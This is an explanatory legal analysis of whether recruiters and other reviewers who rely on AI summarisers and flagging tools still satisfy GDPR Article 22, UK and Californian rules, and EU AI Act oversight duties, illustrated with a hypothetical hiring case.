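# Whether AI-assisted human reviewers still satisfy legal demands for human oversight

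## What AI-assisted human review is and why laws ask for a human

In AI-assisted human review, a person checks an AI system's outputs with the help of other AI tools. Many laws require a person to take part in decisions that rely on AI, or to watch over an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. There is often far more to check than one person could read, so organisations give reviewers software to help, and much of it is now AI.

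Suppose an employer receives 1,000 job applications. A model scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100, and an AI assistant summarizes each applicant's CV, cover letter and answers to the employer's questions in half a page. Another tool flags 80 scores as doubtful, perhaps because they don't match the CV. A recruiter must then sign off on every interview or rejection before the letter goes out. If she has two working days, she can spend just under a minute on each application. If she spends five minutes on each of the 80 doubtful ones, she has about 37 seconds for each of the other 920.

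These numbers are hypothetical, but automated scoring of job applicants is common. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) describes hiring as a series of decisions, from finding candidates to the final choice, and notes that many tools are used for screening, where an employer cuts a large pool of applicants to a manageable size. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, took evidence from over 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* (2026) and concluded that many employers who automate recruitment probably make some decisions without meaningful human involvement. The recruiter with her 1,000 signatures is at least involved, but how meaningful her involvement is depends on what her tools do.

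### The review chain

The primary system is the AI system whose outputs or actions a human has to review or oversee, which here is the scoring model. The summarising assistant and the tool that picks out doubtful scores are oversight aids, meaning AI tools that help the human review. The recruiter is the reviewer. The decision is whether to interview or reject the candidate. The score is only an input to that decision, although a score that nobody questions comes close to being the decision. An intervention is anything the reviewer does to change what happens. She might overrule a score, set it aside and read the whole file, or report a pattern of odd scores to someone who can switch the model off.

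Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give a more formal version of this chain. They separate a task layer (the job, the AI system and the people who use it) from an oversight layer around it, and they describe oversight as a repeating loop of monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding whether to act, and intervening. One of their worked examples is also about hiring. An AI system transcribes recorded video interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Bad audio causes transcription errors, more often for applicants whose first language is not English, and those errors can lower the rating. The hiring manager has a warning tool that tracks audio quality and the rate of wrongly transcribed words, and when the transcript looks unreliable, she can ignore the rating and assess the applicant herself. A technician monitors how the system performs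 across groups of applicants and can stop it, and compliance officers assess whether reported problems are matters of fairness.

The warning tool in that example gives the manager fairly modest help. It alerts her that the transcription went badly, and she still assesses the applicant herself. The assistant that summarises 1,000 files also counts as support for a human reviewer, but it takes over much more of the work, because its output is about the applicants and the recruiter may read it instead of their applications.

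### Where AI help can enter

AI can do part of the work before the human looks, such as summarizing the file. A job applicant might have a low score, a two-year gap in her CV and a professional certificate that she earned during the gap. If the summary includes the gap and omits the certificate, the low score will look reasonable, and the recruiter will learn about the certificate only if she opens the file. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, names recruitment as a field where a human can take the final decision after the system's output has already narrowed or tilted the options.

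AI can also help while the human judges. The assistant might add a recommendation to its summary ("reject: no relevant experience"), or a critic tool might list reasons to doubt the score. The recruiter also sees the score itself as she decides, so the primary system and the oversight aid are less distinct than their names suggest. They differ in their roles, since the law requires a human to check the primary system and the employer adds the aid to help with that check.

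Finally, a flagging tool is an oversight aid that selects which cases or actions go to a human, or which ones deserve a closer look. Its mistakes are hard to catch. A recruiter who distrusts a summary can open the file behind it, but a wrong score that the tool fails to flag looks like the 900-odd others, and she has half a minute for each. If the flagging tool and the scoring model learned from similar data, the tool may well miss the model's mistakes.

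The same AI-assisted reviewer can also examine some applications properly and others hardly at all. In an example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager weighs the scores, profiles and answers of the candidates who succeed, but rejects those in the "red" group with a click because of their low automated scores.

### Deciding and overseeing

The recruiter makes the decision, while other people with legal oversight duties only watch and step in when something goes wrong. These two roles are easy to confuse, and the usual terms, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", do not help much.

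In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two roles for the human by what happens if she does nothing. If the process stops, she is a gate, because no output takes effect without her. If the process continues by default and she can redirect or halt it, she is a switch. For example, a computer that acts once a human approves has a gate, while one that gives the human a short time to veto before it acts has a switch. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role differs in kind between these two designs, although a well-known scale of automation levels places them next to each other, as if the second were only slightly more automated.

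By this test, a mandatory sign-off is a gate however routine it has become, so the recruiter is a gate for all 1,000 applications. If the employer changes one setting so that rejections go out at midnight unless she stops them, she becomes a switch, though her working day may look the same. If the employer instead sends her only the 80 flagged files and lets the rest through, she is a gate for those 80. For the other 920, she is a switch if she can see them and stop them in time. Otherwise, she has no part in those decisions as they happen.

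The two main legal tests divide roughly into one for human involvement and one for human oversight. Data protection law (Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, and Article 22A of its UK counterpart) is about human involvement, a person's part in taking a particular decision. The ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?* requires this involvement to be "meaningful". The EU AI Act is about human oversight, people's ability to monitor a system and intervene in it. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that human beings can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while these are in use.

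One person can be both gate and overseer, but Baum and Laux see a real tension between the roles, because someone who has to keep a process moving is badly placed to stand back from it. Being a gate also does not make someone an overseer in their sense. An overseer needs preparation and a real capacity to intervene, and a person who clicks "approve" on everything may have neither. Where nobody else is available to oversee, Baum and Laux suggest having an independent person at a higher level look at overall patterns, or designing the system to flag disagreements between the reviewer and an independent benchmark.

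They also separate a person's causal role from the way she forms her judgement. She may form it alongside the system or through it, and their test is whether she could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means. The test is hard to apply to the recruiter because she could in principle open all 1,000 files, but at 37 seconds each, most of what she knows about most applicants comes from the summary. Baum and Laux allow for matters of degree and hold that effective oversight needs an assessment at least partly independent of the system under scrutiny. AI-assisted review complicates this because the recruiter's view might be quite independent of the scoring model and still depend almost entirely on the summariser.

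### Automation bias and over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach use a definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a shortcut in place of careful searching and thinking. This can lead to a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong output, as when the recruiter rejects a strong applicant because the score was low. It can also lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not alert her to it, as when the recruiter overlooks a wrong score that the flagging tool failed to flag.

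Over-reliance is narrower. Automation bias is a tendency, whereas over-reliance is something that happens in a particular case, and researchers can count it if they know what the person thought before the AI gave its advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possible outcomes when the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right:

| Person's first judgement | AI advice | Person's final judgement | Outcome |
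|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own view | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes to the AI's view | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes to the AI's view | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own view | Incorrect self-reliance |

A reviewer who often overrules the machine is not necessarily a good reviewer, because she may be rejecting correct scores. Researchers call this mistake incorrect self-reliance or under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts the ideal from earlier research that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

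When the first judgement and the advice agree, the table can't show whether the person relied on the AI or simply thought the same thing. The recruiter has no first judgement to compare, because the score is already on her screen when she opens the file. For real review work, it makes more sense to say that she over-relies on the AI when she accepts a wrong output in a case she would have judged correctly without it. That is harder to observe, because somebody has to find out how she, or recruiters like her, would have judged the same files unaided. This definition also leaves out the cases she would have got wrong anyway. In those cases the AI did not make her judgement worse, but a wrong decision still went through with human approval.

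Reviewers can over-rely on AI without being lazy or acting in bad faith. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that definitions from several fields describe over-reliance as typically unintentional, a result of trust or expectations that do not match the system. A recruiter who has seen 300 sensible scores in a row has some reason to expect the next one to be sensible too.

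### Why laws ask for a human

The most familiar reason to require a human is to catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, recount how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to identify fraud, charge people with it and take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its findings were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, the error rate was lower but still 44 per cent. After a class action, the state committed to involving a human in every fraud determination.

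Lawmakers also want to protect rights, above all the right not to be discriminated against, and to keep someone accountable. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that an AI system cannot be liable because it has no legal personhood. A human can also treat people as individuals by giving them reasons, listening to their side and noticing circumstances that the system does not take as input.

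That list is incomplete. Crootof and colleagues count nine possible roles for the human, including slowing a process down, taking over when the machine fails and preserving jobs. They warn that an organisation can also keep a human to take the blame for outcomes she had no power to change. They complain that policymakers rarely say which role they intend, and that nobody can assess whether the human is doing any good without knowing this. The omission matters more when reviewers use oversight aids. A good flagging tool might help the recruiter catch more wrong scores than she would alone. It is much less clear that an applicant whose summary she skimmed for 37 seconds has been treated as an individual, and scholars disagree about whether the law's purpose requires the judgement to be the human's own.

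The basic definitions also set no limit on how much help a reviewer may have. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that "may be technologically supported", and Article 14 itself calls for "human-machine interface tools", so using software does not by itself disqualify a review. But according to the EU supervisor's briefing, a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, whoever signs the decision. The recruiter is somewhere between these two cases. The law requires a human but does not specify how much of the reading, comparing and choosing what to doubt she can leave to AI before her signature no longer meets that requirement.

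## Data protection law: a human must take a real part in each decision

Data protection law comes closest to setting such a limit because it applies to each decision separately. For each person affected, the organisation has to be able to show that a human took a real part in the decision.

Two recruiters at the employer with 1,000 applications can serve as test cases. Ana reads the score and the half-page AI summary, then signs. Ruth also opens the CV, the cover letter and the applicant's answers before she signs. Ana finishes in two working days, while Ruth, at five minutes per applicant, needs more than ten.

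### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Rejecting a job applicant can be such a decision, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

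The GDPR does not define "solely", but the EU's data protection authorities interpreted it in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), usually cited as WP251. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If a single click by an employee were enough to take a decision outside Article 22, the article would protect almost nobody. The human's part has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

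Ana and Ruth differ mainly on the requirement about data, because Ana has not considered anything that the summary omits. They have the same job and the same powers, so authority and competence do little to distinguish them.

In a WP251 example close to both recruiters' situations, a system in effect produces a recommendation, and a human reviews it and considers other factors in making the final decision. That decision is not solely automated. Ruth gets her other factors from the file, but Ana gets hers from the AI summary. Ana's decisions therefore fit the example only if one AI tool's output can count as an "other factor" when she reviews the output of another. The authorities wrote this before AI summaries were common, and they probably pictured a person reading a file.

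WP251 also gives the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications, who may find it practically impossible to draw up a shortlist without a fully automated sift. The contract exception may then apply, in which case no human has to take part at first. An employer with 1,000 applications would struggle to use this argument, since Ruth could read them all in a little over two weeks.

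### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to an earlier step in the decision process. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after she received a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lender made the decision and that SCHUFA only supplied information.

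In case C-634/21, the Court of Justice applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score, and SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. On the third condition, the German court that referred the case reported that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

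The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender generally could not explain it either, because it lacked the information. The ruling therefore makes putting a human at the end of the process much less useful for avoiding Article 22. Even if a bank clerk signs every refusal, Article 22 already applies to the score if the clerk nearly always follows it.

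The court did not say what counts as "strongly", and "almost all cases" is the best clue to what it meant. If an outside company supplies the applicants' scores and Ana rejects nearly everyone who scores below 40, her position looks a lot like the lender's. Ruth's is harder to classify. She might read every file carefully and still reject 97 per cent of the low scorers, either because she defers to the score or because the score is good. Outcome figures alone can't show which explanation is right, so someone would have to find out what Ruth decides when she can't see the score.

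The SCHUFA reasoning extends easily from a score to an AI recommendation. "Reject: no relevant experience" is closer to a decision than a number is, and a recruiter who adopts such recommendations in almost all cases draws strongly on them by any ordinary reading. A summary is a harder case, because it need not evaluate the applicant and the reviewer still has to reach a decision from it. But the selection of facts may settle the outcome, for example if the summary mentions a two-year gap and omits the certificate earned during it. The reasoning would fit best where summaries rank or characterise people ("limited experience for this role") and reviewers rarely check the underlying application, and poorly where a summary lists dates and job titles and the reviewer does the comparing.

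The argument for treating a summary as a decision of its own is also weaker when the employer runs the summariser itself. SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, and the ruling refers to a third party that receives the score. An employer that runs its own tool is responsible for the whole process, so an applicant has somebody to ask, and the gap that worried the court is smaller. This does not help Ana much, because the employer still has to show that her final decision was more than a signature on automated processing.

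### The Uber and Ola rulings: showing that the review was real

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on such a claim in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Its software detected suspicious patterns, and Uber said that a specialist team then examined each case and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. A lower court had accepted in 2021 that this was enough human involvement.

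The appeal court did not accept Uber's argument and concluded that the human part was not much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, or shown that they did much beyond acting on what the software reported. The drivers had also had no chance to talk to the employees. On paper the process had looked rather good, with specialists and a second reviewer, and many organisations that use AI offer less.

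In the Ola case, the court also treated some intermediate outputs as automated decisions, including a score for the probability that a driver was committing fraud and an earnings profile that affected which rides drivers were offered. Eight months later, the court in SCHUFA similarly considered earlier steps in the process as well as the last one.

The practical lesson from Uber is that an employer who defends Ana's AI-assisted decisions will need to show what she looked at, which her software probably logs. A log showing 1,000 approvals at about a minute each, with no files opened, would be hard to explain. Ruth's log would help her employer, but it would prove only that she opened the files. The ruling also suggests that a second reviewer adds little if both people read the same AI output.

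### The Commission's proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The article currently gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, except in three situations. The new wording would drop that phrasing and state that such decisions are allowed only in those three situations. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

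Critics saw this change as substantive. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban to make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also described a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seem to have had similar doubts. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a first compromise text in the Council that appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure.

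A later draft dated 22 June, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), brings back the right "not to be subject to a decision". Its preamble keeps the Commission's point about contracts, so an organisation would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could take it.

The proposal is not yet law. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and that talks can start only when the European Parliament has its own. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February. A joint draft report from two parliamentary committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation,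 Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

The dispute matters less for Ana and Ruth than its prominence suggests. The Commission's wording and the Council's June draft both deal with when an organisation may leave the human out, but neither defines "solely" or describes what a human has to do. The indirect effect could still matter. If the contract exception becomes easier to use, an employer with a doubtful human review might stop defending it, declare the process automated and offer applicants the safeguards instead. Applicants could be better off, since a real review on request may protect them better than a 37-second review they didn't request.

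### The UK: "meaningful human involvement"

The UK has already made a change of this kind. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards" instead of a prohibition with exceptions.

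Article 22A defines a solely automated decision, which the EU text does not, as one in which no human played a meaningful part. Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. As safeguards, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation when human involvement is or is not meaningful, so a minister could settle whether reading an AI summary is enough.

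If Ana's involvement is not meaningful, her employer has made automated decisions and owes the applicants the safeguards, but it has not necessarily broken UK law. The rule for sensitive data is stricter. Suppose an applicant explains in her cover letter that illness caused the two-year gap, and the scoring model uses the letter. The employer may then automate the decision only under narrow conditions, one of which is the applicant's explicit consent. If it doesn't meet those conditions, the lawfulness of the rejection could depend on whether Ana's involvement was meaningful.

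The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 gives the most detailed account of what the human has to do. In the chapter published as the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the regulator sets out five criteria. It calls them non-exhaustive. Applied to the two recruiters, they come out like this:

| What the human should do or have | Ana: score and summary | Ruth: score, summary and file |
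|---|---|---|
| Assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Right moment, but little to assess the score against | Yes |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | Yes, if the employer really lets her overrule scores | The same |
| Have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Depends on her training, which would need to cover the summariser | Depends on her training, but she can catch the summariser's mistakes herself |
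| Take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based | Only as far as the summary includes them | Yes |

Most of the criteria concern the reviewer's position and preparation, and an employer can meet those by giving Ana a good job description and a training course. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the draft puts more emphasis than before on the reviewer's capacity. Ana has a serious problem with the fifth criterion, because she relies on the summariser to decide what is relevant, which is a large part of a reviewer's job. For a simple application, a good summary may still give her the relevant factors in condensed form.

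The draft has firmer wording about reviews after an applicant complains. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) separates human involvement, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, which a person can request after an automated decision. For an intervention, the organisation should give the reviewer access to "all relevant data and original facts" that the system used, so an AI summary alone is not enough. The chapter on involvement has no equivalent sentence, although its five criteria are otherwise nearly the same. The original reviewer probably needs the facts too, since it would be odd for the ICO to want a well-informed reviewer only after a complaint, but the text leaves this open. It also leaves open whether access, which Ana has for every file, is enough or whether the reviewer has to use it.

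The human should apply the criteria to every decision about a person. The ICO explains that occasional spot checks are not sufficient because the decisions nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. If a recruiter reads 80 flagged files properly and approves another 920 based on a score, she may have been meaningfully involved in only the 80.

The ICO words its timing rule more strictly than its five criteria. Organisations "must" ensure that the human is involved before they apply the decision to the person and while it can still change, whereas the criteria are things the human "should" do. Building the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. Nor does a review that happens only if the customer complains, as in the ICO's example of a bank that sets credit limits automatically. If rejections go out at midnight unless a recruiter stops them, the employer meets the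 timing rule only for the applications she has reviewed by then, because the others had an opportunity for human involvement but no actual involvement.

In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. So a person can meaningfully decide a case that software has selected, at least when the data are simple enough to check. It also helps that employees the system doesn't flag get no warning, whereas in hiring, applicants who aren't flagged may still be rejected.

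The guidance is still a draft. The ICO (2026) took comments on it until 29 May 2026, and *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026) explains that it will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Neither the final guidance nor the code seems to have appeared by mid-November. *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, refers to both as forthcoming. Both are needed because organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, according to evidence cited in the ICO's (2026) impact assessment for the draft.

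### California: two ways to define the human's part

The California privacy regulator's definition is shorter than the ICO's and in one respect clearer. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, such as hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

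To count as human involvement, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these is missing, the business generally has to notify people before it uses the technology, answer their requests for information about it and let them opt out, with exceptions that include some hiring tools.

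Ana very likely fails this test because she has not reviewed the CV and cover letter, which are obviously relevant to whether the employer should interview someone. Even if she treats the summary as "other information", it is also the output of a technology that processes personal information, so she would need to review the file alongside it. Ruth passes, provided she understands what the score means and can overrule it.

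An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, meaning that its output is a key factor for the person who decides. That wording might have covered Ruth's tools too, however carefully she read the files. The regulator dropped it in 2025, so the final rules let a business give its reviewers as much AI help as it likes, as long as the reviewers also analyse the other relevant information.

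SB 1120, a Californian statute in force since 1 January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional can decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must be competent to evaluate the particular clinical issues. They must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

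SB 1120 is a much stronger rule than the privacy regulations, because an insurer cannot satisfy it by notifying the patient and offering an opt-out. It also calls for a reviewer who understands the patient's condition, whereas the ICO wants one who understands the AI system. Ideally a reviewer would understand both, because a doctor may spot a clinical mistake without knowing that the tool tends to make it, and someone who knows the tool's error rates may not recognise an error in a scan report.

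The statute doesn't apply to recruiters, but a hiring law could easily copy its method of listing what the human has to consider. Such a law would require the recruiter to review the application itself before rejecting anyone. Ruth would comply, but Ana would have to argue that reading an AI summary of a document counts as reviewing the document. Insurers could make the same argument when a physician reads half a page about a 300-page medical record, and SB 1120 doesn't resolve it. The statute requires a human only for adverse decisions, so a tool can still approve care. A similar rule in hiring would let Ruth skip reviewing only the applications of people she invites, who are usually a small share of applicants.

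### What the rules leave open about oversight aids

None of these texts has a rule on AI tools that help the reviewer. They were written for a process in which one machine produces an output and one human compares it with other material. WP251 calls this material "other factors", the ICO calls it "relevant data" and California calls it "other information". Each phrase works well as long as the material reaches the reviewer without passing through another AI system.

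Relying on an AI summary differs from relying on a human assistant's notes in a way that matters under Article 22, because the assistant has read the file. A manager who rejects applicants after reading those notes may never open a CV, and nobody would call this automated decision-making. An employer could argue that an AI summariser only does the assistant's job, but if Ana works from an AI summary, no human has read the file. Everything she is told about the applicant comes from automated processing, and the human contribution is whatever she adds in a minute of thinking about it.

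That contribution may be real. Ana might notice that the score and the summary don't fit together, or that the summary describes an unusual career that the model was unlikely to score well. This works better if the summariser does not see the score. A summary written to explain a score of 31 will tend to mention whatever supports that score, so Ana in effect gets the same opinion twice. The texts don't require employers to keep the two tools separate, although doing so would improve her review more than a longer summary would.

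A reviewer who reads the original material and can overrule the system probably passes all of these tests as currently worded, with some doubt about SCHUFA if she nearly always agrees with the score. A reviewer who reads only the summary probably fails the Californian definition and would have serious difficulty satisfying WP251 and the ICO's draft guidance. Many real reviewers will fall between these two. They might work from a summary in which every statement links to a passage in the file, and follow the links when something looks odd. The ICO's objection to spot checks seems to apply to the applicants whose links nobody follows. An employer could answer that the recruiter considered each applicant individually and chose how closely to look. The draft guidance has no example that would settle the question.

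## The EU AI Act: people must be able to oversee the system

Ruth opens every file before she signs, so she is unlikely to have a problem under data protection law, but she could still be a poor overseer under the EU AI Act. Suppose the scoring model gives applicants with foreign degrees six points too few on average. Ruth might read all 1,000 files carefully and never notice, because no single file shows the pattern. A tool that compares average scores across groups would show it in seconds. The AI Act is about whether people can monitor a system and correct it, and part of that job is nearly impossible without software.

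The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Here the provider is the software company that sells the scoring model, and the deployer is the employer. Article 14 governs how providers build the system, and Article 26 governs how deployers use it and whom they put in charge of oversight. Both articles cover only high-risk systems, which include AI for recruiting and selecting people.

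According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not change whether a use listed in the Act is high-risk. One of the draft's examples is a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters, who can override it. The tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. This makes sense because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and it would be odd if meeting that requirement took a system out of the high-risk class.

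### When the duties start

Neither article applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, postponed them. The regulation became law on 27 July 2026, but the proposal to reword Article 22 of the GDPR, which is part of the same package, is still a proposal. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

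If a scoring model is already on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly after that date. An employer who connects a new AI summariser to an old scoring model in 2028 will therefore have to work out whether the design has changed significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

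There is also little official guidance on Article 14 so far. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor has published its own *Human oversight guideline*.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) requires that "natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider must design the system to allow this, with suitable interface tools where needed. Whether anyone then oversees it depends on the deployer.

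Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. That aim favours oversight aids to some extent. If the group comparison catches discrimination that Ruth would miss, it serves the aim better than her careful reading does.

Under the third paragraph, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the software company could include a group comparison in its product or instruct employers to run one. An aid that the employer chooses itself, like Ana's summariser, has a weaker legal basis. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when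 they carry out the provider's measures, which gives the employer some room to use such an aid. But deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, so a provider can limit AI help in ways the Act itself does not. If the instructions require recruiters to check low scores against the CV, Ana is not following them when she reads only a summary.

The fourth paragraph requires the provider to deliver the system in such a way that the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned" are "enabled" to do five things. It mentions tools only as means of doing them, with "interpretation tools and methods" in the point about interpreting the output and a "stop" button in the last point. An oversight aid can help to enable these people, but it can't be one of the overseers the provider has to enable.

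| Ability under Article 14(4) | What an oversight aid can supply | What the person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies | Much of the detection, and error rates in a usable form | Knowledge of what the system does badly, and a response |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Reminders, or a count of how often she agrees with the score | The awareness |
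| (c) Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of the score | Some check on the explanation |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Grounds for doing so | The decision |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | An alarm and a button | The choice to press it |

The aids help most with monitoring, but they also make reviewers dependent on them. A recruiter who monitors the model only through a dashboard will not notice the model's problems if the dashboard fails. Article 14 does not specify how much of the monitoring may be done through a tool. A sensible reading is that she can still "duly monitor" the model if she knows what the tool does and does not check. She would then have to understand the aid's limitations as well as the model's, though point (a) mentions only the high-risk system.

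Point (b) has the same gap, and it matters more here. The point requires awareness of over-relying on the output of a high-risk system. Ana may know that she shouldn't trust the score too much and, for that reason, trust the summary instead. Unless the summariser is also high-risk, the provider of the scoring model can satisfy the wording of point (b) while Ana over-relies on the summariser.

Point (c) requires that the reviewer be able to interpret the output correctly. A chatbot can easily write a paragraph on why an applicant scored 31, but the paragraph may be wrong. If it attributes the score to a lack of experience, when the model in fact lowered it because of the two-year gap in the applicant's CV, Ana has a clear but wrong interpretation, and would have been better off knowing that she didn't understand the score. An explanation helps with point (c) only if it reflects how the model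 arrived at its output, and usually only the provider can test this.

If the employer went further and let a second AI correct doubtful scores automatically, this might well protect applicants better than Ana does. It would not supply ability (d), because no human would have decided anything, and a person would still need to be able to override the corrected score. Similarly, software that halts the scoring model when error rates jump could be an excellent safety measure and much faster than a technician, but point (e) would still require that the technician also be able to halt the model.

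The text does not seem to require that one person have all five abilities. It refers to natural persons in the plural and qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate and proportionate". An employer could let the recruiter override individual scores, while an analyst watches for patterns and a technician can stop the system. This division suits oversight aids because each person can have the tool that fits their task, but it fails if everyone assumes that someone else is looking at the applications.

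Article 14(5) sets a special rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. One example is matching faces in a station's camera footage against a database of suspects. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only confirms a traveller's identity. The deployer may take no action or decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this double check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

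This paragraph has no rule about tools, so two officers could presumably both use software that enlarges the images and marks similar features. But if the same software has marked the same similarities for both, the second officer's confirmation adds much less, for the same reason that the Amsterdam court found Uber's two employees unpersuasive. The requirement to check "separately" would mean most if at least one officer compared the raw images before using the software.

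### The employer's side: Article 26 and automation bias

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to human beings with suitable competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". Only "support" could refer to software, and it could equally mean time, colleagues or a manager who backs the recruiter when she overrules a score. Whatever it means, support is required in addition to competence, training and authority, so a good summariser can't make up for a recruiter who doesn't know what the job requires.

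Article 26 also affects how well anyone can check the oversight later. Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control from a high-risk system for at least six months. If the summariser is not high-risk, this duty does not cover its logs, which may be the only record of what Ana actually read. An employer who wants to defend her decisions in court would be wise to keep them anyway. Deployers who use a system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about people must also tell those people that the system is being used. An applicant would thus learn about the scoring model, but not necessarily about the summariser that condensed her application for the recruiter.

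The Act's treatment of automation bias fits poorly with this division of labour, because providers must enable awareness of the bias but control only some of its causes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how the Act splits responsibility between providers and deployers, and the difficulty of enforcing a duty of awareness.

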